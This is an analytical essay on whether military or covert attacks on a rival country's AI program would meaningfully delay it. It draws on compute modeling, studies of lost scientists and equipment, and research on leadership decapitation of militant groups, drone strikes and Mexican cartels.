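Two of the model's assumptions shorten the delays. The first is that the target spends whatever it takes to return to its original schedule. A country that ran short of money or changed its mind would take longer. The second is that AI increasingly speeds up its own improvement. If this feedback is weak, algorithms will improve more slowly and the target will depend on new chips for longer. If it is stronger than the model assumes, the delays will be shorter.

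The target can also respond by pooling its remaining compute. In one version of the model, the government gives the leading developer 90% of the country's surviving compute and 90% of any built later, and the developer uses all of it for research and none to serve customers. This nearly cancels the effect of a large one-time attack on both existing compute and chip production.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the country has 100 units of compute, and its leading developer holds 25, using 15 for research and 10 for customers. An attack destroys half the country's compute. If the developer then receives nine-tenths of the remaining 50 units, it has 45 for research, three times as many as before. Even if the attack destroyed 90 percent of the country's compute, the same share would give the developer 9 units, more than half of its original 15. The modeler also finds that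 the lightest attacks can leave the leading developer with more compute than it would have had without an attack.

Pooling compute would also change how developers compete. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader with a close rival has little room for precautions. A government that gave one developer nearly all the compute would remove any close domestic rival, and the developer could be more careful if foreign competitors were far behind. But an attack is likely to come from a foreign competitor that is not far behind. And once the developer stopped serving customers, fewer people outside it would use its systems and notice their faults.

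### Whether the time is worth having

The modeler calls the delays that strikes produce "low quality", meaning less useful than the same amount of time gained peacefully. An attacker wants time either to escape domination by its rival or to let researchers solve alignment, and the modeler thinks an attack undermines both aims. A strike proves to the target that the attacker is a threat, so the target has less reason to treat the attacker generously if the target reaches superintelligence anyway. If the attacker demands inspections in exchange for peace, the target will be under great pressure to cheat. The modeler also expects the target to disperse its frontier projects into hardened facilities under military or intelligence oversight, and to prioritize AI capabilities that could defeat the new threat.

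The simulation tracks chips and algorithms to produce dates, and it models the lengths of the delays and the effect of pooling compute. The claims that governments would pool their compute, and that the project would move into hardened sites and come under military control, are political predictions. The modeler makes a reasonable guess that pooling is extremely likely, because the fears that would prompt a strike would also prompt a government to take over its AI industry, and the strike itself would create a shortage of compute.

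The prediction that safety would suffer is less certain. Moving to secret facilities would, almost by definition, reduce outside visibility, but testing and internal oversight could improve or get worse. A security agency might rush the work, but it might also set stricter rules about who may alter a model or connect it to other systems, and an army also has reasons to want AI that obeys orders. Weapons programs that governments rebuilt after an attack are better evidence on this point than any simulation of compute.

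The argument also applies only to the target. Alignment researchers in other countries could still use the extra years if the attacker slowed its own program too. If the attacker kept racing, superintelligence might arrive almost as soon as it would have without the attack, but in a different country.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that an underground data center takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and if they are right, an attacked project could not move underground quickly. If an ordinary data center takes two years, an underground one would take six to ten, which is longer than any delay from an attack in the modeler's rough range. An underground center designed for the largest project of its day would also probably be too small by the time it opened. The target would have to choose between rebuilding quickly in the open, where the attacker could strike again,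 and rebuilding slowly underground.

This is a good argument against full hardening in the first few years, but a government has cheaper ways to make a project harder to attack or watch. It can spread the work over existing sites, stop publishing results, restrict foreign visitors and post guards. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that dispersal can protect a frontier-scale project, and it would probably offer much less protection than a bunker. But secrecy is quick and cheap to impose, so a government could respond to an attack by hiding much of its work almost at once, even if a bunker would take a decade to build. The high cost of a bunker also matters less to a government that believes its survival depends on the project.

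### Equipment, people and software

The compute model leaves out researchers' skill and software that can be copied, which an AI program also needs. An attack would affect these differently from compute. Economists have measured what happened when other kinds of research suddenly lost equipment or people.

German and Austrian universities lost both scientists and facilities within about a decade. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists, and Allied bombing later damaged university buildings. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016) used these events to compare the value of people and facilities, since neither depended on how productive a department was about to become. Losing 10 percent of a department's human capital, meaning its scientists' skill and knowledge, lowered its output by 0.2 standard deviations. Losing 10 percent of its physical capital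 lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, a quarter as much.

In the 2012 version of the study, Waldinger also found that departments with bombed facilities had recovered by 1961, while those that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, when the data end. Losing star scientists did the most harm because stars attract other successful scientists, and the quality of new appointments fell once they were gone.

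For AI, the comparison between people and buildings is more useful than the dates. Recovery from the loss of buildings may have taken until 1961, which is fast only compared with recovery from the loss of people, which had not happened by 1980. An AI program that took until 1961 to recover would have lost the race long before then. German universities were also rebuilding in a ruined and occupied country, whereas a large AI power might have most of its economy intact after a strike on its data centers. Much of today's research also depends far more on costly equipment than university science did in the 1940s, and an AI developer can do very little without chips.

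More recent evidence suggests that losing equipment can do lasting harm to research. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021), from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, examined 111 explosions, fires, floods and similar events at research institutions. The affected scientists published fewer papers and received fewer citations afterward, and the fall in output was substantial and persistent for those who lost specialized equipment.

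The two findings are compatible if what matters is how easily a laboratory can replace what it lost. A scientist may spend years building an instrument or adapting it to a single line of research, and no factory makes another. AI chips are highly specialized, but they are mass-produced and interchangeable. While the factories run, losing chips should resemble losing a university building more than losing a unique instrument. If production stopped for years, the surviving chips would become as hard to replace as the instrument, which is why the compute model gives such different delays with and without working factories.

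Software is easier to protect than people or equipment. A model's weights are a file, so a developer can keep copies in several places and load one onto new chips as soon as they arrive. Bombing a data center would therefore stop the work under way there, but the program may still have the models it had already trained. Covert sabotage is the greater danger to software, since developers who fail to notice the tampering may copy the damage along with the weights. Once they discovered it, they would have to go back to a version they trusted and repeat the work done since then.

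As AI systems do more of the research themselves, a program's expertise will become partly software, which it can copy, so the death or departure of a researcher will set it back less. But AI systems need chips to run on, so an attack on compute would stop both their work and their experiments. The compute model captures part of this by making the pace of algorithmic progress depend on compute. A program whose AI does most of the research may therefore be harder to cripple by removing individual scientists and easier to slow by destroying chips.

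How well a program recovers from losing its leading researchers depends on whether others can take their place. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, examined what happened to areas of the life sciences after an eminent scientist died while still active. They identified 452 such deaths between 1975 and 2003 and used keywords and title and abstract words to find each scientist's small subfields. They then compared each subfield with similar ones whose eminent scientists had lived, so that a general rise or fall in publishing would not distort the result. About two-fifths of the deaths were sudden, and the main results also held for those alone, so it is unlikely that the results depend on scientists having arranged for successors before they died.

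After a star scientist died, the star's former collaborators published about 21 percent fewer papers in the subfield. Scientists who had never worked with the star published about 9 percent more, and within five years their extra work made up for the collaborators' decline. The number of these newcomers' papers among the most cited 1 percent rose by about 38 percent, and most of the new work did not build on the star's. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure while that person was alive.

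If AI research worked the same way, an attack that killed a leading researcher would hurt that person's project, but the country's AI effort could recover and might move in a new direction. The successor program would come partly from people with different methods and perhaps different attitudes to safety. Papers and citations cannot show whether the newcomers were more or less careful than the scientists they replaced.

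Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to "big science", where research needs so much money and equipment that a few large teams make up the whole field. Frontier AI fits that description better than the life sciences do. The researchers also found signs that fewer outsiders entered when the star's collaborators formed a close-knit group or held positions that controlled funding and publication. Frontier AI developers control their own compute, and a government that responded to an attack by pooling the surviving chips would leave outsiders with even less compute.

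## Do organizations survive the loss of a leader?

An attack can also target the people who run a project. Decapitation means killing or capturing an organization's leader to weaken it. Governments have often done this to militant groups, and Jenna Jordan's *Leadership Decapitation* (2019) draws on 1,276 killings and arrests of terrorist leaders between 1970 and 2016. Attacks on weapons programs are far rarer, so research on decapitation offers the largest body of statistics on what happens when governments attack an organization to make it less dangerous. Militant groups differ from AI programs in obvious ways, but studying attacks on either requires working out what the target would have done without the attack.

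### Two opposite results

Political scientist Jordan's first publication on the subject, *When Heads Roll* (2009), covers the years 1945 to 2004. According to a summary in The Dish's *Cutting The Head Off The Snake* (2011), 53 percent of groups that lost a leader fell apart, compared with 70 percent of groups that did not. Decapitation was also more counterproductive against older groups. Taken at face value, the percentages mean that killing a leader helps a group survive.

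Bryan Price's *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012) reached the opposite conclusion. It covers 207 terrorist groups from 65 countries that were active between 1970 and 2008, leaving out most groups that had made fewer than four attacks or killed nobody. By the end of the period, 71 percent of the groups that had lost a leader to death or capture no longer existed (93 of 131), compared with 58 percent of the other groups (44 of 76).

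Price then used a survival model to estimate the hazard, which is the rate at which groups that have lasted until a given year end during that year. The model accounted for each group's size, ideology, allies and rivals, and for the wealth of the state it was fighting. The hazard was 3.6 to 6.7 times as high for groups that had lost a leader as for groups that had not, depending on whether Price assumed that the effect lasted for one year, two years or the rest of the group's life.

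Older groups suffered less. Price's formula for the ratio between the two hazards is

*e^(2.17 − 0.073t)*,

where *t* is the number of years since the group's first year. The ratio is 8.8 in the first year, 4.2 ten years later and 2.0 after twenty years. Price concludes that decapitation may have no effect by about the twentieth year, presumably because the estimate is then too uncertain to tell apart from 1.

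Jordan's 2019 book used more data and again found no overall benefit from removing leaders. Groups that had lost leaders were no more likely to end than other groups, and their activity did not fall significantly. Larger, older, Islamist and separatist groups were less likely than others to collapse or decline, and the most active groups became more active after losing a leader.

### How selection misleads

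A selection effect is a misleading comparison that arises because the groups attacked already differed from those left alone. Suppose there are 100 weak groups, 80 percent of which will soon dissolve, and 100 strong groups, 40 percent of which will. Suppose also that losing a leader makes no difference to any of them. Governments worry more about the strong groups, so they kill the leaders of 60 strong groups and 20 weak ones.

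Suppose there are 100 strong groups and 100 weak ones, and that 40 percent of the strong groups and 80 percent of the weak ones dissolve whether or not they lose their leaders. If governments reach the leaders of 60 strong groups and 20 weak ones, 50 percent of the groups that lose a leader dissolve, against 67 percent of the others, and decapitation seems to preserve groups. If weak groups protect their leaders badly, so that governments reach the leaders of 60 weak groups and only 20 strong ones, the figures are 70 percent and 53 percent, and decapitation seems to destroy groups. This gap is as wide as the one in Jordan's 2009 figures, although killing leaders has no effect in this example.

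Timing can mislead in the same way. A group that falls apart in its first year has had little time to lose its leader, so it usually counts as one that kept its leader. Simple percentages therefore make decapitation seem to lengthen a group's life. Price's model avoids this error by counting a group as decapitated only from the year it lost its leader.

The model cannot rule out, however, that groups already failing were more likely to lose their leaders. To check, Price looked at leaders who died of illness or in accidents, since no government chose those deaths. Their groups were about 2.5 times as likely to end as groups that had not lost a leader this way, which suggests that the loss itself does damage. But there were few such deaths, and the result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Groups whose leaders resigned or were expelled also ended sooner.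 This may be because any change of leader endangers a militant group, or because groups in trouble change leaders more often.

A record of attacks on AI projects would have the same flaw. A state would probably attack the rival project that looked most advanced, which would also tend to have the most money and the best staff to help it recover. Comparing such projects with ordinary ones that nobody had attacked would make AI programs look better at surviving attacks than they are.

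### Treating luck as an experiment

In 1916, an American team infiltrated the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa's camp and poisoned his breakfast coffee. Villa drank at least half of it and was only slightly ill. Governments choose when to go after a leader, but Patrick Johnston argues in *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) that luck of this kind often decides whether the attempt succeeds. Hit-or-miss comparisons therefore treat success as largely a matter of luck and compare what follows successful attacks with what follows failed ones.

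In the invented example, suppose that governments try to kill the leaders of 40 weak and 80 strong groups, and that half of the attempts on each kind succeed. The groups whose leaders were killed and those whose leaders survived then have the same mix of weak and strong. In both sets 53 percent dissolve, so the comparison correctly shows that killing a leader has no effect on whether a group dissolves.

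Johnston collected 118 attempts to kill or capture the top leader of an insurgency, 46 of them successful, from 90 campaigns between 1975 and 2003. Compared with a failed attempt, a successful one raised the chance that the campaign ended that year by 27 percentage points and the chance that the government won by 32 points. These effects are large, since only about 9 percent of campaigns ended in an average year and the government won about 5 percent.

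The evidence on violence is less solid. After Johnston controlled for the region and the method of attack, insurgents who had lost their leader made an estimated 50 to 80 percent fewer attacks, and fewer people died. Without those controls, neither attacks nor deaths fell reliably.

The design works only if successful and failed attempts happened in similar circumstances. Johnston found that the countries in the two sets of cases were alike in wealth and system of government, and that the fighting took place in similar terrain. Only the countries' populations differed noticeably. But these measures don't describe the groups themselves. Johnston notes that followers sometimes give a government the information it needs to find their leader. If disillusioned followers are more likely to do this, successful attempts will more often be against groups that were already disintegrating, and the comparison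 will exaggerate the effect of losing a leader.

A difference in outcomes between successful and failed attempts also does not show that attacking was better than doing nothing. Suppose a group has a 10 percent chance of collapsing this year if the government leaves its leader alone. A successful attempt raises the chance to 15 percent, and a failed one lowers it to 5 percent by rallying the group's supporters. If only 40 percent of attempts succeed, the average chance of collapse after an attempt is 9 percent, slightly lower than if the government had done nothing.

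Johnston tested for this by matching years with attempts to similar years without any. Successful attempts raised the chance of the campaign ending by 28 percentage points. The estimated effect of failed attempts was a decrease of up to 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Since 39 percent of attempts succeeded, an average attempt raised the chance by about 9 points, which would still roughly double the usual chance. The matching depends on the features Johnston could measure, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison of successful and failed attempts. Jordan (2012) argues in *Article Review 15*, a review of the two 2012 papers, that judging the policy also requires following groups that never lost a leader. Some groups that survived a failed attempt may have lost leaders in earlier attacks.

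### Different definitions of success

Better methods alone would not settle the dispute, because the researchers measured different things. Jordan's 2009 study counted decapitation as a success if the group collapsed within two years. Price objects that this standard is too strict, and that effects may take longer to appear. In Price's data, only 40 of the 131 groups that lost a leader ended within two years. Jordan replies that if a group declines ten years after losing its leader, something else may have caused the decline. Johnston measured whether the campaign ended or the government won in the year of the attempt to remove the leader, and either can happen while the group still exists.

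Whether the loss of a leader weakened Peru's Shining Path depends on how success is measured. Johnston writes that the capture of its leader, Abimael Guzmán, in 1992 crippled the group's bid for power. Jordan dates the significant fall in the group's activity to the arrest of a later leader in 1999 and counts the earlier cases as ineffective. Guzmán's capture would therefore have satisfied a government that wanted to keep the group from seizing the state, but not one that wanted to stop the killing.

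The researchers also studied different organizations and leaders. Johnston's cases are guerrilla campaigns, whether or not the guerrillas attacked civilians, while Price and Jordan study groups that used terrorism. Johnston and Price count only the top leader. Jordan's book also covers other high-ranking members, and its cases come from about 180 groups that suffered an average of seven losses each. Jordan argues that looking only at top leaders may favor the view that decapitation works. But a data set that includes the arrests of lesser figures may understate the effect of removing the top leader.

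Studies contradict each other on how a group's age changes the effect of losing its leader. Johnston found that a successful attempt to remove a leader raised the government's chance of winning by 46 percentage points in campaigns that had lasted more than ten years and by 28 points in shorter ones. Johnston suggests that the loss may break the morale of fighters who are already tired. But the 46-point figure rests on 27 cases, and Jordan points out that Johnston put all campaigns longer than ten years into a single category. Price and Jordan both found that decapitation loses most of its effect only after about twenty years.

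Poor data add to the uncertainty. In a 2021 roundtable on Jordan's book, introduced by Stephen Tankel's *No Silver Bullets*, Craig Whiteside of the US Naval War College challenges the book's figures for al-Qaeda in Iraq. The book uses a global database of terrorist attacks and lists five by the group in 2006. Whiteside had collected 1,104 statements that the group and its successor issued that year, more than 90 percent of them claiming one or more attacks. With so many attacks missing, the book's count cannot show whether violence rose or fell after the Americans killed the group's founder in June 2006. Whiteside still thinks a better count would have strengthened Jordan's conclusion.

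All of these data sets end by 2016, before Israel killed the leaders of Hamas and Hezbollah in 2024. Both groups were more than 35 years old and had extensive organizations and many supporters. Jordan's theory implies that they would survive, and Price's estimates imply that losing a leader at that age would do little to end them.

### What helped groups to survive

In *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark*, Jordan (2014) attributes a group's resilience to bureaucracy, popular support and ideology. In a bureaucratic group, people have defined duties and written rules, so work can continue and a successor can take over. Jordan writes that older and larger groups tend to be more bureaucratic, which helps explain why they last. Supporters supply money, shelter and recruits. A religious or separatist ideology helps because followers learn it from their community and don't need a particular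 leader to explain it. Applying this theory to al-Qaeda, Jordan concluded that the deaths of Osama bin Laden and other senior figures were unlikely to cause a significant decline.

Price starts with why a terrorist leader may be hard to replace. Terrorist groups are violent, so they depend on charismatic leaders who can persuade people to risk their lives. They are secret, so they avoid writing down how they operate in case the state finds the documents. Their leaders also fear internal rivals and may refuse to train a deputy, as Guzmán did. Their members join more for a cause than for pay, so a successor has to inspire as well as manage them.

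Drug cartels are also violent and secret, but they exist to make money, and the profits attract new leaders even when the job is very dangerous. Price cites a leaked 2010 report by US border officials, which found that removing key cartel figures had no effect on the drug trade. Price also notes that legitimate companies limit what any one leader can do, and that researchers often find that changing a chief executive has less effect than they expected.

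Jordan and Price disagree about how some traits affect a group's survival. Jordan found that larger groups last longer after losing a leader, while Price found no difference by size. Jordan also expects religious groups to be resilient. In Price's data, religious groups were less likely to end than nationalist groups as long as they kept their leaders, but almost five times as likely to end after losing one. Price thinks the loss hurts religious groups more because their leaders interpret the cause for their followers.

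The Islamic State illustrates how fear of further attacks can make a group harder to destroy. Whiteside writes that the killing of Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the founder of al-Qaeda in Iraq, prompted the movement to standardize how it chose its leaders. A little-known Iraqi with the right religious credentials took over, and the group began to attach authority to the office instead of the person. When American forces killed a later leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, in 2019, the movement appointed a successor without revealing his real name, and none of its provinces abroad withdrew its allegiance.

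### What carries over to an AI program

A state-backed AI program has most of the traits that protected militant groups and few of the weaknesses that Price describes.

| Trait | Evidence from militant groups | In a state-backed AI program |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucracy | Jordan: defined duties and clear succession help groups survive | Strong, with deputies, departments and formal appointments |
| Written know-how | Price: secret groups write little down, which makes succession harder | Strong, with code, records and stored model weights |
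| Allies and sponsors | Price: groups with allies were up to 52 percent less likely to end | Strong, with public money and other companies to draw on |
| Motives that outlast a leader | Price: organizations that pay well replace leaders easily | Usually strong, but weaker if the staff follow a particular founder |
| Popular support | Jordan: supporters supply money and recruits | Uncertain, but a foreign attack could increase it |
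| Age | Price and Jordan: groups over about twenty years old lose little | Weak in a new company, strong in an old ministry or army |

A sponsor's wealth probably matters even more than the table suggests. Price found that militant groups ended sooner when they fought richer states, which can spend more on hunting them. A state-backed AI program has a government's wealth behind it, and often a legal system and an army as well. Militant groups with state sponsors would be a closer match, but Jordan excludes them from the data.

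Some AI companies may be more vulnerable to the loss of a leader than a ministry would be. A young company whose researchers joined because they believed in its founder resembles the cause-driven groups in Price's theory, and it might lose staff if the founder died or went to prison. Even then, the researchers could move to another developer in the same country, and the government could appoint someone else to run the project.

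Measures of a militant group's danger are harder to apply to an AI program. For a militant group, fewer attacks and fewer deaths are a reasonable sign that it has become less dangerous. Price treats a group as finished if it makes no attack for two years. An AI program can do no visible harm for years while it builds a system that could cause a catastrophe, and one that showed no activity after an attack might only have continued in secret. These figures also do not show how carefully the survivors worked. Militant successors sometimes change their tactics, but an AI program's recklessness depends on things like testing and oversight, which counts of bombings do not measure.

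An attack on an AI project would also usually hit equipment or software and leave the project's leaders in place to organize the recovery. If organizations with these traits often survive losing their leaders, a program that keeps its leaders is even more likely to survive, unless it also loses its supply of chips. Militant groups have no real equivalent to that supply.

Johnston's results also come from wars in which the government kept fighting with soldiers, police and informers after the attempt. Johnston warns that removing a leader works better as part of a wider campaign than on its own. A single strike on a rival's data center would not apply that kind of pressure, and keeping up such pressure inside another major power's territory would mean a war.

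## Do successors behave worse after a leader is killed?

A group that survives the loss of its leader may act differently under the next one. Political scientists have measured such changes by counting how often militants attack, and whom, after a strike on their leader. The killings of Iranian nuclear scientists are more like an attack on an AI program, but there have been too few to analyze statistically in this way.

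### Leaders who restrain their followers

Attacks on civilians often make governments less willing to give in to the attackers. In *Why Groups Use Terrorism* (2015), an article for the website Political Violence at a Glance, the political scientist Max Abrahms gives the example of Japan, where terrorist attacks increased support for repealing the constitution's ban on war-making capabilities. Abrahms and Philip Potter think militants attack civilians anyway because their leaders cannot stop them. Leaders have usually served longer and learned that killing civilians reduces support for the group. Lower-level members have more to gain from violence, for example through loot or promotion.

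In *Explaining Terrorism* (2015), Abrahms and Potter found that militant organizations in the Middle East and North Africa were more likely to attack civilians if they lacked centralized leadership. They also found that groups along the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan became much less selective about whom they attacked when drone strikes weakened their leadership. Their third case was the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade, a Palestinian group that turned to terrorism during the uprising of the early 2000s, when pressure on its leaders left low-level members free to act as they wished.

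The comparison of organizations is the weakest of these tests, because whatever keeps a group from having a strong leader may also make it violent. But an early version of it, presented as a talk, is relevant to attacks that kill nobody. *Explaining Violence Against Civilians* (Stam and Potter, 2013) found that, across more than a hundred organizations, attacks on civilians were just as common where leaders were in place but could not get their instructions to the rank and file as where groups had no strong leader.

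In *Leadership Matters*, Abrahms and Mierau (2017) compared drone strikes that killed their target with strikes that missed, and found that militants attacked civilians more after the successful ones. However, they had to treat all the militant groups in Afghanistan and Pakistan as one, and their data stop in 2011. Drones also became more accurate over the years, so if attacks on civilians were growing at the same time for other reasons, successful strikes would seem to cause them even if killing leaders made no difference.

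*The Wane of Command* (Rigterink 2020) followed 13 militant groups separately from 2004 to 2015. News reports described 137 drone strikes in Pakistan as aimed at a named leader. Such reports tend to exaggerate people's importance after their deaths, so Rigterink counted only the 45 strikes on people whom Stanford University's Mapping Militants Project independently listed as leaders. Fifteen of these strikes killed the leader and 30 did not. Some targets had already left or had not yet arrived, some were only wounded, and some turned up alive after credible reports of their deaths.

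The hits and misses were similar in location, target group, the leader's importance and earlier trends in violence, but the hits came about two years later on average. Rigterink therefore compared each group with itself before and after a strike and removed changes that affected all groups in the same month. The table shows how many more attacks a group made after a hit than after a miss.

| Months after the strike | Counting all al-Qaeda branches | Leaving out most al-Qaeda branches |
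|---|---|---|
| 1 | +23% | +7% |
| 2 | +48% | −8% |
| 3 | +70% | +20% |
| 4 | +13% | −5% |
| 5 | +10% | +7% |
| 6 | +53% | −1% |

Only the increases in months two, three and six of the middle column are statistically significant. Groups made about seven attacks a month after a miss, so these increases amount to three to five extra attacks. The number of attacks did not change significantly after a miss. The effect of a hit disappears after about seven months.

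The right-hand column shows how much the result depends on al-Qaeda. Its branches in Iraq, Yemen, North Africa and elsewhere carried out all but 44 of the 1,849 attacks attributed to it in the data. When Rigterink counted only al-Qaeda's core and its branch in the Indian subcontinent, the effect disappeared. Rigterink defends counting the branches because al-Qaeda's leaders in Pakistan at least tried to control them. Reducing the branches' attacks was also one purpose of the strikes. Even so, the finding is mainly about attacks in distant countries after a leader was killed in Pakistan, and those countries had conflicts of their own.

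The results fit a loss of control better than the other explanations Rigterink considered. Attacks that the group did not claim rose by 55 percent in the third month and 68 percent in the sixth, as one would expect if members were doing things their leaders wanted to disown. Small affiliated groups, many of them splinters, were more likely to make their first attack in the third and fifth months. The increase in violence was also concentrated in al-Qaeda and the Taliban, which had the strongest central control and therefore the most of it to lose. But only seven of the 15 successful strikes hit those two organizations, and six of the seven hit al-Qaeda.

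Rigterink found more violence after a leader's death, but not a shift from military to civilian targets. Groups in the data averaged 5.07 attacks a month, and 5.06 of those had a civilian target, so a rise in attacks on civilians is almost the same as a rise in all attacks. Attacks on military targets also rose, by 70 to 80 percent in the same three months.

### Less violence where the drones flew

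Johnston and Sarbahi (2016) studied the same drone campaign in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* and found that it reduced violence. They relied on the fact that chance events such as bad weather help determine whether a strike happens in one week or the next. Between 2007 and 2011, strikes were associated with fewer and less deadly militant attacks, and with fewer attacks on tribal elders. The results do not suggest that these effects lasted.

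In *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, Mir and Moore (2019) compared parts of Pakistan's tribal areas where American drones could fly with parts where they could not. The drone program was associated with 9 to 13 fewer insurgent attacks and 51 to 86 fewer casualties a month in the affected area, which had suffered about 21 attacks and 100 casualties a month in the year before the program. These estimates cover the whole program, including surveillance and American cooperation with Pakistan as well as the strikes. Mir concludes in *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited* that the strikes degraded the groups they targeted but also harmed civilians.

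These findings can all be true, because the researchers made different comparisons in different places. Mir and Moore asked whether an area was less violent with a drone program than without one. Rigterink compared groups that all faced the threat of drones and asked whether killing a leader led to more attacks than missing him. Mir and Moore, like Johnston and Sarbahi, measured violence in the tribal areas, whereas the increase Rigterink found came from attacks outside both Pakistan and Afghanistan. Within Pakistan, Rigterink found no significant increase in attacks in any month and a fall of about 20 percent in the fourth month.

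Militants may also have moved their violence to cities, which the drones did not cover. *The drawbacks of drones*, co-written by the political scientist James Igoe Walsh, presents evidence that the strikes encouraged this shift. The gains from drone strikes look even smaller over two decades and beyond Pakistan. The Lieber Institute's *Drone Strikes, Military Advantage, and Armed Conflict* (2022) summarizes a review of more than 60 empirical studies and al-Qaeda's correspondence. The review found that the strikes had no discernible effect on al-Qaeda's growth or total number of attacks, though they reduced nearby terrorist activity for up to a few weeks.

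The local fall in violence may be a poor guide to what would follow an attack on an AI project. An attacker might stop work at one site, as drones suppressed attacks in the tribal areas, while work continued at sites the attacker could not monitor. The fall in violence also came from a program that kept aircraft over the same territory for years, not from a single strike.

### Cartels and heads of state

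Mexico's campaign against drug cartels gives further evidence on what happens after groups lose their leaders. Calderón, Robles and colleagues (2015), in *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico*, examined the capture or killing of 18 top leaders and 119 lieutenants between December 2006 and the end of 2010. Governments often go after leaders where violence is already rising, so the researchers compared each affected municipality with an average of unaffected ones, weighted to match the path of its homicides over the previous five and a half years. They estimated the effect as the difference in homicides between the two after a leader was captured or killed.

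In the six months after a top leader was removed, homicides of men aged 15 to 39, which closely track drug-related killings, were about 36 percent higher than in the comparison group. Homicides of everyone else were 34 percent higher. Neither difference was statistically significant after six months, but in neighboring municipalities homicides of people other than young men were about 30 percent higher in the second half of the year. Removing a lieutenant had no clear effect in the same municipality, but the government's count of drug-related deaths rose by 52 percent in neighboring municipalities with a port, airport, rail hub or border crossing.

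The estimated effects of losing a top leader rest on only 13 municipalities, but the analysis has held up. In 2022, other researchers checked Calderón and colleagues' work using the original data and code, and reproduced 13 of 15 claims. The two failures were minor. Both involved a result exactly on the threshold for significance, and one also involved a sample size that did not match. An independent study, *Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence* (Lindo and Padilla-Romo, 2018), also found that violence rose after a kingpin fell in places where the kingpin's organization operated. In a summary, Lindo and Padilla-Romo add that the extra deaths were mostly among working-age men. Domestic violence and infant mortality did not change, which makes a general decline in local conditions a less likely explanation.

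Phillips (2015), in *How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?*, found that after Mexican drug cartels lost leaders, violence fell at first and then rose as groups broke up and new ones formed to supply the market. The early fall followed only arrests, not killings, and only the removal of mid-level leaders. On the website Good Authority, Phillips argues that removing leaders might work against political groups such as terrorists but is especially likely to backfire against criminal ones. As with a cartel, the market for an AI company's product would remain after the company lost a leader, and others could try to supply it.

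Assassinations of national leaders give a more encouraging result. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) compared successful and failed attempts on world leaders from 1875 to 2004. When an assassin killed an autocrat, the country was 13 percentage points more likely to move toward democracy the following year than after a failed attempt. The assassinations also affected the intensity of small conflicts. A state resembles a government-run AI program more closely than a militant group does, and power often became less concentrated after these assassinations. The result suggests that the effect depends on what kind of leader dies. A program whose director regularly overruled the safety staff might become more careful without that director.

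### Violence and the risk of accidents

None of these researchers measured the kind of recklessness that matters for AI. Militants who attack a market mean to kill the people in it, whereas developers who skip a safety test do not want a disaster and would suffer from one themselves. A group could attack civilians more often and still handle its explosives as carefully as before, just as an AI program could become more hostile to its rivals without testing its models any less.

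The studies are more useful as evidence about organizations, because they show conditions under which people stop following rules that their leaders used to enforce. Whether the same would happen in an AI program depends on how each mechanism works.

### Lost control and new commanders

Economists call a conflict between someone who gives orders and someone who carries them out a principal-agent problem. A militant leader controls followers by giving them orders and by rewarding or punishing them. Both require contact, which helps an enemy find the leader. As Rigterink explains, a leader who fears drones may give up some control to stay hidden, and a new leader probably has less control to begin with. When a leader has less control, violence increases if the followers are more violent than the leader and falls if they are less violent.

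This would make an AI program reckless only if its managers were holding back staff who want to take more risk. That is plausible where researchers compete to produce the next breakthrough and a central safety team can delay them. In a program where managers demand speed and engineers ask for more testing, weaker control from above could make the work safer. For the program to become reckless, its director would also have to lose practical control of the staff, which is less likely than in a militant group because a director can still hold meetings, dismiss people and cut off access to computers while under threat.

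An attack can weaken control over a program without killing its leader. Suppose a program has one large data center and a safety board that must approve every major training run. After an attack, the program moves its work to ten smaller sites, each with its own chips. The board may be unable to watch all ten, and a team that is behind schedule could start a run without approval. Officials who order such an attack might count the disorder as a success. According to *Were Drone Strikes Effective?* (2022), American policymakers have often credited drone strikes with reducing al-Qaeda's organizational control. But if that control was what restrained the members, losing it makes the group more dangerous as well as weaker.

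A successor may also keep full control but be less cautious. Hakimullah Mehsud, the leader of the Pakistani Taliban, was reportedly ready to join peace talks when a drone killed him. The group then split over whether to negotiate, its members debated whether civilians were legitimate targets, and its attacks increased. Rigterink cites this case as an example of loss of control, but the change in who was making the decisions could also explain it.

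Calderón and colleagues describe a change in the other direction. One faction of the Tijuana cartel favored kidnapping, while another, which had strong political and business connections in the city, wanted to focus on drug trafficking. After the authorities arrested the head of the kidnapping faction in January 2010, the rival leader regained control of the cartel and restrained its members from kidnapping.

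An AI program would follow the pattern of Mehsud's group if the managers it lost had been more careful than their replacements. For example, a civilian director who insisted on months of testing might give way to a military commander with orders to recover the lost time. Killing the director would create the vacancy directly, while destroying a data center could lead the government to dismiss the director for failing to protect the site or to transfer the program to the army. The program would become more reckless only if the new commander valued speed more than reliability and the government let that preference decide what gets tested. A commander who expected to be blamed for a failed system might test more.

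### Splintering, revenge and secrecy

When a cartel loses its leader, rivals see a chance to take its territory, and its own lieutenants may fight for the vacant position. Both kinds of conflict reward whoever is willing to use the most violence. Calderón and colleagues estimated the largest effect in well-connected places next to those where a cartel had lost a leader. The official count of drug-related deaths there rose by 165 percent in six months, though the increase was not statistically significant in health data. However, the Mexico Violence Resource Project notes that after criminal groups have broken up beyond a certain point, further fragmentation may not add to the violence.

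For an AI program to splinter in this way, its parts would need enough chips, staff and software to work separately. The government would also have to tolerate the split, or be too weak to prevent it. Most large AI powers would more likely pool their surviving compute, which would reduce the number of competitors. The danger is greater in a country that leaves AI to private companies. If an attack wrecked the leading company, several others of similar strength might compete for its researchers, customers and government contracts. Each could promise faster results than its rivals and cut testing to deliver them. Destroying the leading company's chips would probably cause this more reliably than killing its chief executive.

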